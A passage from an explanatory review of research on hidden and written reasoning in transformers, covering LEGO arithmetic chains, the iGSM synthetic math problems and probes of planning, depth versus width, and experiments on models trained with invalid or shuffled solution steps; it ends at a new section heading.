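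Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison with pretrained chatbots in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to solve chains of additions and subtractions, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b", without writing out the steps. When the clauses always came in order, the transformer solved all problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Experiments on its activations showed that it computed each result in turn and used it in the next step.

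When training included shuffled clauses, accuracy on five-step problems dropped to about 40%. The network did well when it could get the answer by adding up all the numbers with their signs. In the example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer of 9 in any order. This method fails if the second clause is "b = 3 − a", because subtracting a flips the signs of the earlier numbers. The network solved at least 90% of five-step problems with no clause that subtracts a variable, but at most 20% of those with exactly one.

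Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two large open models, all from 2024, and told them to answer directly. Clauses that subtract a variable again caused errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when a problem had two such clauses, whatever the order of the clauses. The model did better on nine-step problems with no such clauses than on three-step problems with two, so the length of the reasoning can't be the main difficulty.

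A pattern of errors found in a small network also appeared in pretrained models. Lin and colleagues conclude that the large models probably use the same shortcut, but they examined activations only in the small one. The large models might instead compute each step but be worse at subtracting a variable without writing anything down. They were also tested without writing out their steps, which is an unusual way to use them.

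### Writing the steps down

Writing out the steps makes a chain much easier to solve, because the model works out one variable at a time and can then read its own result. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that even a one-layer transformer can learn to solve LEGO this way. To write the next value, the model must find its latest answer and the one clause that gives the next operation to apply to it. Both contain the same variable, so attention can find them by matching tokens, much like an association head. The rest of the layer then applies the operation.

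Longer chains are harder because they contain more irrelevant clauses that draw attention away. Suppose that after training on two-step problems, a small share ε of the attention goes to irrelevant clauses. Ignoring constant factors, the share in a problem with *L* steps is then at most

$$\frac{L}{L + 1/\varepsilon}.$$

If ε is 0.001, about 1% of the attention goes to the wrong places at 10 steps and half does at 1,000. How far the model can generalize therefore depends on how small training makes ε.

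According to the proof, this depends on the group. In some tasks, exactly one operation leads from any given value to any other. For example, if the operations add a number from 0 to 5 modulo 6, only adding 3 leads from 1 to 4. The model then has to find the right clause to get the right answer, so training makes its attention very precise. If the operations are all the ways of rearranging five items, 24 of them move an item from one given place to another. Attending to the wrong clause can then still give the right answer, so training does less to correct the error. Here the proof guarantees success only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

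Experiments with a similar one-layer model agreed with this. After training on chains of five steps, it was nearly perfect on chains of 160 in the modulo-6 task but did not generalize nearly as far in the rearrangement task. The explanation may be incomplete, though, because a random wrong clause gives the right answer about equally often in both tasks, one time in five in the rearrangement task and one time in six in the modulo-6 task.

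Huang and colleagues also extended the weaker result by having the model solve problems twice as long as those in its training, training it on its own solutions, and repeating the process. After going from 5 steps to 10, 20 and 40, it too could solve chains of 160. This is notable because, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve rearrangement chains of arbitrary length without written steps.

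The proof makes strong assumptions, however. Most of the attention parameters stay at zero, and the model is trained on the operations first and attention afterwards. The model also has no positional encoding, which most transformers use to represent each token's place in the text. Huang and colleagues think leaving it out helps, because their model has to find clauses by their variables rather than by their positions. They suggest positional encodings may be one reason other transformers fail on longer problems.

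## Probing hidden reasoning in generated grade-school problems

In LEGO, every clause belongs to the chain, so a model never has to pick out the relevant variables. An iGSM problem can include quantities irrelevant to the question, which the solutions in the training data leave out. To imitate these solutions, a model has to choose a suitable quantity for each line before writing it. Ye and colleagues built both the problems and the probes to test whether their model plans a solution in its activations.

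### How the generator builds a problem

The program starts from one of four hierarchies, each with four levels of about 100 items. In one of them, ecosystems contain creatures, creatures contain organs, and organs contain cells. For each problem, the program takes two to four neighbouring levels and picks a few items from each. It then draws lines between items on adjacent levels to form the *structure graph*. Each line stands for a quantity stated in the problem, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh.

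The hierarchy also implies quantities that the problem does not state. The number of organs in a manatee is the sum of the counts for each kind of organ it has, and the number of organs in a salt marsh is the number of manatees times the organs per manatee. To compute these, a model must classify an ileum (part of the small intestine) as an organ. No single problem contains this information, so the model can only learn it from many problems.

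Next, the program sets how the quantities depend on each other. Each stated quantity can depend on up to four things, one of which may be a random number. The program first builds the part of the dependency graph that the answer requires, adjusts it until the solution has exactly the intended number of operations, and then adds quantities that the answer doesn't need. Finally, it writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences, and puts the question first or last.

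Puduppully and colleagues give a small example. The generator's English is stiff ("The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 18"), but in ordinary words the problem is:

> A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.  
> A manatee has 18 ilea.  
> An estuary has 2 walruses.  
> A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.  
> How many organs does a salt marsh have?

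The walruses are irrelevant. The rest of the problem takes five steps, with all arithmetic modulo 23:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | stated | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee (implied) | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh (implied) | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

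Each row counts as one operation, so the problem has an op of 5. In general, a quantity with *t* arrows pointing to it in the dependency graph counts as max(1, *t* − 1) operations, so copying a value is one operation and adding four quantities is three. For comparison, *GSM-Infinite* (2025) found that the problems in GSM8K take from 2 to just over 12 operations. The generator's other measure of difficulty, ip, is the number of stated quantities, which is 4 here.

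The training solutions contain only the needed quantities and compute each one before using it. Each sentence names a quantity, gives it a random letter and calculates it, as in "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18."

To keep training and test problems apart, Ye and colleagues reduce every solution to a template by removing the numbers and replacing each name with its type, stated or implied. A hash function, which always turns the same text into the same arbitrary-looking number, then assigns each template a number from 0 to 22. Templates numbered below 17 are used for training and the rest for testing, so the model never sees a test template during training.

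### What the model can do

Ye and colleagues trained one set of models on problems with up to 15 operations and 20 stated quantities, and another on problems with up to 21 operations and 28 stated quantities. The program generated new problems throughout, and the first set of models each processed roughly 39 billion tokens. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. With the question last, the 12-layer model got these results, as Ye and colleagues report:

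| Operations in training | Accuracy in the trained range | Accuracy at the top of the range | Accuracy beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 15 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.8% at 20, 76.8% at 23 |
| up to 21 | 100% | 99.4% | 94.4% at 28, 82.8% at 32 |

The problems with more steps contained about as many tokens as the training problems, so the model didn't face unfamiliar text lengths as well. This makes the result good evidence that the model can carry out more steps than any training solution contained, though how many more is less certain. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with the same recipe for the easier set, and it scored almost 20 points lower at 23 operations. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), the accuracy of a model trained on arithmetic problems with 2 to 15 operations fell rapidly from 16 operations on.

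The model's correct solutions also contained almost no unneeded operations, with an average of 0.00 or 0.01 at every difficulty, including difficulties beyond those in training. Ye and colleagues infer that the model plans which quantities it needs, rather than using the cruder strategy of computing every quantity it can until the answer turns up.

However, Puduppully and colleagues point out that every training question asks for the last quantity in the dependency graph, so a simpler procedure might produce the same solutions. The next section discusses this objection. Ye and colleagues tried "re-asking", keeping the text of a problem but asking about a different quantity in it. The model still solved about 91% of the re-asked problems at both 20 and 28 operations, but at the highest difficulty its correct solutions now contained an average of almost 0.5 unneeded quantities.

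### Six questions for the probes

An ordinary probe tests for a fixed property, such as whether a word is a noun. That doesn't work for iGSM because the quantities change from problem to problem. The researcher might want to know whether the answer to one problem depends on the number of manatees in a salt marsh, while the next problem is about cheese in supermarkets. Ye and colleagues therefore developed V-probing, or variable probing, in which the researcher includes the quantity's name in the probe's input.

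The probe's input is the text up to the point being examined, followed by the quantity's name between two special markers. The trained model processes this input with its parameters frozen, and a linear classifier predicts the answer from the last layer's activations at the closing marker. Because the model was not trained on text in this format, training the probe also makes a small adjustment to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into the model's first activations. The adjustment has rank 8, so it can change those activations in only 8 independent directions out of 768.

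The probes address six questions about quantities A and B:

| Probe | Question | Where in the text |
|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | Does the answer require A? | after the problem and the question |
| dep(A, B) | Does A depend on B, directly or indirectly? | after the problem, before a question that comes last |
| known(A) | Has the solution already computed A? | between solution steps |
| value(A) | If so, what is its value? | between solution steps |
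| can_next(A) | Could the next step compute A? | between solution steps |
| nece_next(A) | Could the next step compute A, and does the answer require it? | between solution steps |

All six probes had high accuracy. When the question came last, the nece probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. The can_next and nece_next probes stayed above 98% even on problems longer than those in training.

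Some of these figures overstate the probe's performance because most of the correct answers are "no". Always answering "no" would score 83% on dep and 92% on nece_next, so Ye and colleagues also report accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" cases. On dep, the probe was about 99% accurate on both. On nece_next, it recognized 99.3% of the suitable next steps at 15 operations and 93.4% at 23, a steeper decline than the overall accuracy shows.

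The same probes did worse on a control transformer with random parameters, except on some of the hardest problems. The classifier and the adjustment to the embedding layer therefore can't have solved the task alone, and most of the probes' performance must come from what the model learned in training.

### What the probes establish

Ye and colleagues conclude from the nece results that by the end of the problem the model "already knows the full list of necessary parameters", where "parameters" means quantities. They compare this to a person planning a solution on scratch paper, except that the model does it without writing.

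The results show that the trained layers can work out whether a quantity is needed without any written steps, which is a substantial amount of hidden reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the model had already listed the needed quantities before the probe. V-probing adds A's name after the end of the problem, and all 12 layers then process that name with access to the whole problem. The layers could be working out whether A is needed only after the probe names it. An ordinary probe would avoid this ambiguity by reading only activations from before A was named again.

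It is also unclear whether the model uses the information when it writes a solution. Training the probe took 100,000 steps, as many as training the model on the easier problems, though with smaller batches. That training might have adjusted the embeddings to put the model's existing abilities to a new use. The control with random parameters doesn't rule this out, since a random network has no abilities to redirect. An intervention like the one Wu and colleagues used for variable binding could settle the question. If the model relies on the activations that mark a quantity as needed, changing them should make it leave that quantity out of its solution.

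The most ambitious claim concerns dependencies between quantities that the answer doesn't require. For such an unneeded quantity A, the dep probe was still right about 99% of the time on whether A depends on B. No training solution ever computes A in these cases. Ye and colleagues call this a "level-2" skill, one that people don't normally use because they reason backwards from the question. They suggest it may be the first evidence of a language model learning a useful skill beyond what its training data requires, and perhaps a hint of "where the G in AGI can come from". (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

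How surprising this is depends on what "unneeded" means. To tell whether the answer requires A, a model must determine whether the quantity in the question depends on A, which is the dep question with one of the two names fixed. A model that can do this for any question has already learned most of what the dep probe tests, and the probe supplies the second name much as a question would.

When the question comes last, the model reads the whole problem without knowing what it will have to compute, then has only a limited number of layers to work with before it must write the first step. Working out in advance which quantities depend on which leaves less to do at that point, so ordinary next-token training could reward this early work even though no solution mentions the unneeded quantities.

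Ye and colleagues partly answer this by also training models on problems with the question first. These models could have ignored whatever the question didn't require, yet the dep probe was still right at least 97.8% of the time when A was unneeded. But the sentences were still shuffled, so when a problem mentions salivary glands, there is often no way to determine whether they matter until a later sentence connects them to the question. A more decisive test would put the question first and then work backwards from it, describing each needed quantity only after another quantity that uses it. The model could then discard every unconnected sentence immediately. If the dep probe still succeeded for unneeded quantities, the "level-2" interpretation would be much more convincing.

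### Predicting errors

The best evidence that the probes detect something the model uses comes from the model's unneeded steps. Ye and colleagues looked at re-asked problems that the model had solved correctly but with some of these steps. On the harder set, the nece probe classified about 90% of all quantities correctly, but it wrongly classified as needed 76% to 83% of the unneeded quantities that the model went on to compute. On the easier set, the figure was 51% to 68%. Because the probe uses activations from before the model starts writing, an observer could have predicted many of these steps.

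They also examined incorrect solutions and looked for the first quantity in each that the model shouldn't have computed at that point. The nece_next probe is right about 99% of the time overall, but it wrongly classified roughly half of these quantities as right to compute next. Many errors therefore can't be explained as the model having the right plan but producing the wrong token.

The superfluous steps that the probe could predict before the first line were in correct solutions. But for errors that made a solution wrong, the reported evidence comes from probes between the steps, so it supports detecting a mistake during the solution, just before the model makes it.

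Both figures also cover only cases where the model made a mistake. To use the probe as an alarm, we would also need to know how often it raises a warning when the model makes no mistake. A shared error makes it more likely that the model uses the information the probe reads, but doesn't prove it, because a confusing problem could mislead both the model and the probe. Ye and colleagues took the finding as a reason to train models on solutions that contain errors and corrections, which a later section covers.

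### Does hidden planning require depth?

To compare depth with width, Ye and colleagues trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers at two sizes. They write in the introduction that a 16-layer model with a width of 576 activations per token beats a 4-layer model with a width of 1,920, although the 4-layer model is twice as large. According to their list of models, the model with a width of 576 had 20 layers, and the 16-layer model had a width of 640. The conclusion holds for either model, because on problems with 32 operations, after training on problems with up to 21, the wide 4-layer model got 27.3% right, the 16-layer model 88.5% and the 20-layer model 87.4%.

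Most of the difference in accuracy is between 4 and 8 layers. Among the larger models, accuracy was 27.3% with 4 layers, 82.6% with 8, 88.0% with 12 and 90.9% with 20. Four layers are clearly too few for this task, but the case for using more than 12 is much weaker.

Ye and colleagues attribute the need for depth to the hidden planning. They trained separate nece probes on each layer and sorted the quantities by their distance from the question in the dependency graph. Probes on early layers were accurate only for quantities close to the question, while probes on later layers were also accurate for more distant ones. The model seems to search backwards from the question as activations pass through its layers. The 4-layer model also did much better when the question came first, scoring 53.2% instead of 27.3% at 32 operations. This fits the explanation, since the model can then start looking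 for relevant quantities while it reads. Ye and colleagues add that a search of *t* steps doesn't necessarily take *t* layers, and that the model would need less depth if its training solutions spelled out the planning.

The iGSM result is compatible with OpenAI's scaling law, although the researchers' conference summary says that it refutes the law, which it paraphrases as "only size matters". The law concerns how well a model predicts web text, and the paper notes that mathematical reasoning makes up only a tiny fraction of such text. A model design could therefore be much worse at reasoning with hardly any effect on its average prediction error. The iGSM result is a reason not to judge reasoning by prediction error alone.

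Other experiments with models trained from scratch mostly support the finding that depth matters. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes small transformers with 2 to 5 layers that answer questions by combining several facts without written steps. The more facts a question required, the more layers the model needed, as the paper's theoretical analysis predicts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), the task is to predict a sequence several steps ahead. Predictions three steps ahead improved with depth up to about 12 layers and depended less on width, but those four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers.

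*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports the opposite for a synthetic logic task called ProsQA. Every model had about 15 million parameters. Those with 2 or 4 layers scored above 90%, while narrower ones with 8 or 12 layers scored 10 to 20 points lower. This may be because the models feed their activations back in as extra hidden steps, which lets them reuse the same few layers. It may also be that a 12-layer model this small is too narrow for the extra depth to help.

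### Depth in pretrained models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for the same relationship in 132 publicly available pretrained models. They found that models with more layers tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. This agrees with the iGSM ranking, though it doesn't show that depth caused the difference.

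The explanation has less support in pretrained models. If a pretrained model works through a problem layer by layer, it should use its later layers more on harder problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, and measured how much the computations in later layers changed. They used these changes to calculate a depth score, which rises when later layers have more influence. The score didn't increase with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

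Skipping layers in the second half of the 70-billion-parameter model had little effect on what it computed for later tokens. Those layers mainly seem to refine the prediction of the next token. Csordás and colleagues separately tried to predict the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Each layer of the larger model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. The larger model therefore appears to spread similar work over more layers instead of using the extra layers for longer chains of reasoning.

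In the same paper, transformers with 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on only generated mathematics problems, did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. A Llama model fine-tuned on such problems mostly did not. This suggests that the difference comes from pretraining and that moderate further training doesn't remove it. The small models also used more of their depth when Csordás and colleagues didn't train them to predict the questions, whose wording and numbers are largely unpredictable. Web text also contains much that is unpredictable, which may be one reason pretrained models use so many layers to refine predictions.

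The depth scores come from only 20 examples per level of difficulty, and none of the experiments used iGSM, where a model must choose among many interdependent quantities. Pretrained models may plan more deeply on problems that require it. For now, the advantage of deeper models seems to carry over from iGSM to pretrained models, but the explanation that harder problems take more layers does not seem to.

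### The comparison with GPT-4

Ye and colleagues also tested two pretrained chatbots from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They made the problems easier by using arithmetic modulo 5 and a small vocabulary, explained the hierarchy in an introductory paragraph, and included five worked examples. They graded only the final answer, so always answering 0 would have scored about 32%.

GPT-4o solved all 30 problems with 3 operations, 21 of 30 with 10 operations, and 15 of 30 with 11. Ye and colleagues describe its answers as almost random guesses from 11 operations on, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 9 on. With only 30 problems at each level, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. The comparison with the small model is also uneven, because that model had trained on billions of tokens of iGSM and the chatbots had seen five examples.

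The result is now mainly of historical interest. Both chatbots predate models that learn to write long reasoning before they answer, so current models may no longer fail at 11 operations. There seem to be no published iGSM scores for these newer models.

Ye and colleagues considered the kinds of errors more important than the scores. Like their small model, the chatbots computed quantities they didn't need or tried to compute quantities before they had the necessary values. The researchers took this as a sign that their findings about hidden reasoning apply more broadly. But these are the most obvious ways to go wrong on a problem whose quantities depend on one another, and two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine GPT-4's activations to check whether the reasons were the same.

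Researchers can probe the activations of open models, but problems written by people come without a dependency graph to compare the activations with. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) describes one way around this. For each GSM8K problem, it uses the dataset's step-by-step solution to reconstruct a directed acyclic graph (DAG), the type of graph that iGSM uses. It then uses probes to look for that graph in a language model's activations.

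## What the iGSM generator builds into its results

A model trained from scratch on iGSM learns from solutions that all come from one program, so an apparent skill may be a pattern copied from that program. Puduppully and colleagues investigated this by retraining the 12-layer model on problems with up to 15 operations. They altered the training solutions and the test questions, and used a program to check every step the models wrote. More broadly, they worry that people read a chatbot's written steps as a record of how it reached its answer, for example to find out whether it cheated.

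### Checking every step

The checker first parses a trace into named quantities and equations. It then tests whether the trace defines every letter before using it, whether each step uses exactly the inputs specified in the dependency graph, whether the arithmetic is right modulo 23, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace that passes all these tests is valid, whether or not the final answer is correct.

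The test of inputs rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if its value is right. In the manatee problem from the previous section, a manatee's organs are its 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea. The salt marsh also has 21 manatees. If a model adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, it gets the right sum, but the trace is invalid.

The checker doesn't test how a step combines its inputs, so it can miss errors. In one problem, an anteater area has 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none and 1 lizard with 8, which makes 20 bones. The model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the number of lizards by the crocodiles' bones, and got 22. The checker accepted this because all six inputs were correct. Such cases are uncommon. They made up 20 of the 4,096 test problems at 15 operations and 124 at 20 operations.

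### Right answers with invalid steps

The first model learned only from valid solutions without unneeded steps. On problems as long as those in its training, nearly all its correct answers came with valid traces. On longer problems, many did not:

| Operations | Correct answers (of 4,096) | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid only when compared with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
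| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

The last column counts traces that look fine on their own but have a step that uses the wrong quantity, which a reader could see only by comparing the trace with the problem. Most of the others don't parse, for example because they use an undefined letter. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error.

At 23 operations, 377 of the 384 traces in the last column used a wrong input and still led to the right answer. In 234 of them, the wrong input gave the same result as the right one. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The generator makes both outcomes likely, because a quantity can take only 23 values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. In one of the published examples, every quantity is 0. With larger numbers and fewer zeros, more of these errors would have led to wrong answers,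 so the 31.6% figure partly reflects iGSM's arithmetic.

It also can't apply to the original model. The 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported at 23 operations counts only fully valid solutions. Even if their model answered every other problem correctly, at most 23.2% of its correct answers could have had invalid traces, assuming the two checkers are equally strict.

By the same standard, the retrained model solved only 39.7% of these problems. It gave the right answer to 58.0% of them. A second run of the same recipe got 47.3% right, and a run with twice as much training got 58.5%. Puduppully and colleagues don't explain why their models do so much worse than the original. The share of correct answers that had invalid traces varied less, from 29% to 32% across the three runs.

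### Training on damaged solutions

To find out what the written steps contribute, Puduppully and colleagues trained further models on altered solutions, always with the correct final answer. In the "swapped" condition, each problem came with the steps of an unrelated problem. In the "shuffled" conditions, the first part of each solution became a single block of the same tokens in random order, while the rest stayed intact. One model saw no steps at all, and another saw solutions that compute every quantity in the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, whatever the steps looked like:

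| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, needed steps only | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
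| No steps | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Every quantity computed | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |

Always answering 0 scores about 15%, compared with 4% for random guessing, so scores of 15% to 18% show little or no ability to solve the problems.

The swapped model averaged 82% even though it wrote steps that were irrelevant to the questions. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, and then gave the correct answer of 11. It wrote almost the same three lines before correctly answering a question about newts and lizards in a zoo. The model with no steps did better, at 88%, so the irrelevant steps didn't help. Both averages are high because the generator favours short problems, which a 12-layer model can solve in its activations. The swapped model solved all or nearly all problems with up to four operations, 57% of those with nine and 30% of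 those with eleven.

Shuffled steps clearly helped. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model with no steps. None of its traces were valid, because the checker cannot parse the scrambled block, but they still contained values the model used. In one example, it took 13 and 22 from its own block, used them correctly in the readable steps that followed, and got the right answer. In another, it took the wrong number from the block, and the error carried through to the answer.

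This also helps explain why shuffling 10% did no harm. The first line of a solution has no earlier results to use, so it usually copies a number from the problem. When that line is scrambled, the number stays in the text and the later calculations don't change. An "invalid" trace can therefore contain anything from one misplaced letter to steps about a different problem. In this experiment, the useful traces were the ones that still contained most of the right calculation.

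### Planning, or heading for the end of the chain

Ye and colleagues' main evidence of planning is that the model's solutions contain almost no unneeded steps, but the model could simply be copying its training solutions, which never contain any. When a model was trained on solutions that compute every quantity, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unneeded quantities, compared with 99.9% after normal training. When 10% of the training solutions left out the unneeded quantities, the figure was 74%.

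This shows that the training data taught the model to be brief. Brevity may still be hard, because a model must tell which quantities are unneeded to leave them out. The models that compute everything also did better than normally trained ones on 23-operation problems, possibly because their training solutions contained more steps.

A more serious problem is that the standard test gives a model few unneeded quantities to compute by mistake. Each problem states at most 20 quantities, and a long solution uses most of them. Half of the 20-operation problems and 60% of the 23-operation problems state no unneeded quantities.

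Another confound is that in training, the question is always about the quantity at the end of the chain of needed steps. In the manatee problem, this is the number of organs in a salt marsh, and nothing else depends on it. A model that has learned to work towards the end of the main chain will therefore write the same solution as one that reads the question and selects what it requires, so the standard test can't rule out this shortcut. The shortcut isn't trivial, because under Ye and colleagues' published algorithm, unneeded quantities can branch off the chain or even continue it past the quantity in the question.

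Puduppully and colleagues ran two tests to separate these explanations. In the first, they widened the problems to allow up to 48 stated quantities, so that a typical problem had 6 to 11 unneeded ones, but kept the question at the end of the chain. In the second, they re-asked problems, as Ye and colleagues had done, which moves the question away from the end of the chain. These are the results for problems generated with 20 operations:

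| Problems | Question | Accuracy | Correct answers with unneeded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Standard | re-asked | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| Widened | original | 67.6% | 1.3% |
| Widened | re-asked | 76.3% | 9.6% |

Widening the problems hardly increased the number of unneeded steps the model took, so the original result wasn't just due to a shortage of unneeded steps to take. Moving the question increased the number seven- to ninefold. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities the model computed were steps toward the original question's answer, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of the unneeded ones available. For example, when the question asks only for a manatee's salivary glands, the model tends to go on to compute the organs of the manatee and the salt marsh, but it almost never computes irrelevant quantities about walruses.

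Puduppully and colleagues go too far in concluding that the absence of unneeded steps is "a property of how the questions are posed". Even in the widened problems, about 90% of the correct answers to re-asked questions contained no unneeded steps, whereas a model that always worked towards the old target would have added some to most of them. What the model computes evidently depends on the question, but it also tends to follow the main chain. Ye and colleagues' own figures support this. On re-asked problems with 20 operations, their model's correct solutions contained 0.12 unneeded quantities on average, compared with 0.18 in the new study.

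The original study's claim that the model can solve longer problems than any in its training still holds, although the retrained models do so much less reliably. Its claim that the model plans holds in a weaker form, and the evidence for it is now the re-asked questions and the probes rather than the standard test. Puduppully and colleagues didn't examine activations. In the original study, the probe for needed quantities was right 93% to 96% of the time on re-asked problems from the easier set, so the activations mostly reflect the new question. The quantities this probe wrongly marks as needed may reflect the same tendency at an earlier stage. The probe for dependencies avoids this confound when the question comes last.

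There is little reason to expect this particular habit in pretrained models, since ordinary text contains questions about all kinds of quantities.

### Do invalid steps help pretrained models?

Outside iGSM, irrelevant steps have sometimes been much more useful. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The written steps were a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares it considered and their estimated distance from the goal. On new mazes of the same type, a model trained without steps found a correct path 10% of the time, compared with 80% for one trained with correct steps and 83% for one trained with steps from unrelated mazes. As the share of training mazes with wrong steps increased, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that steps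 need to be consistent rather than correct.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how much calculation must happen in sequence. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout on a grid of the same size, while the longer iGSM problems needed more steps that build on one another. They also cite work by Pfau and colleagues, in which meaningless filler tokens worked nearly as well as real written steps on a task whose parts a model can solve in parallel, but did not replace steps that depend on earlier results. Irrelevant maze steps might work like fillers by giving the model more positions to compute in, but nobody has shown this.

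Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and called the results "largely consistent" with the others. They caution that such results are hard to interpret because the model's pretraining data is unknown.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage. The steps named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. In the "wrong steps" condition, both the type and the fact were wrong, but the final answer was right. The datasets were CoTempQA, which asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO, which contains real search queries, and bAbI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

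| Dataset and model | No steps | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTempQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTempQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTempQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Wrong steps gave better results than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse results in four. But except for Qwen on MARCO, even correct steps gave no real advantage over having none. We can't learn much about whether steps have to be right from a task that doesn't require written steps. The largest of the three models also did worst with wrong steps, although Bhambri and colleagues describe its results as consistent with their main findings.

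*Position* (2025) uses the maze results to argue that people should stop treating such text as reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads this line of work, also co-authored the iGSM, maze and question-answering studies, so they aren't independent of one another.

The best evidence on pretrained models comes from a separate group and from tasks where written steps matter more. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model write many solutions to each problem, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned smaller pretrained models on one set or the other. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human-written solutions, 38% after training on model solutions with right answers, and 40% after training on those with wrong answers.

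That doesn't mean wrong steps are better, because many solutions with wrong answers contain mostly correct steps. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten such solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with right answers. Style matters too, since Gemma-2-9B's score on competition mathematics rose from 30% to 37% when the large model only reworded the human solutions, which was higher than with either type of model solution. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach an exact target, solutions with right answers led to scores of 34% to 38%, and solutions with wrong answers to only 16% to 21%.

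Chandra and colleagues also asked the large model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that had correct answers. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B scored 12% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 23% with none of the flawed solutions in the training set, 18% when they made up a quarter of it, and 8% when they made up all of it. The results with shuffled iGSM solutions were similar: slight damage lowered accuracy only a little, and complete damage was worse than having no steps. This pattern is the part of the iGSM result with the best support in pretrained models, while the claim that entirely irrelevant steps help has much weaker support.

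Pretrained models also reach right answers through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues found this in 2022 when people marked the errors in models' solutions to GSM8K problems. It is harder to establish whether this becomes more common on unfamiliar problems, as it does in iGSM, because a program can't reliably check steps in free-form English. *GSM-Infinite*, which tests pretrained models on problems similar to iGSM's, has the dependency graphs needed for such a check, but it grades only the final answers.

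## The DataAlchemy experiments and the claim that reasoning is a mirage

The iGSM experiments raised doubts about how to read a model's written steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University drew a much broader conclusion, mainly from small transformers trained from scratch. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they call written reasoning in language models "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions". They argue that written steps reproduce patterns from the training text and so help only on problems that resemble it. The paper first appeared in August 2025, then in the Findings of ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026.

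### Four letters and two operations

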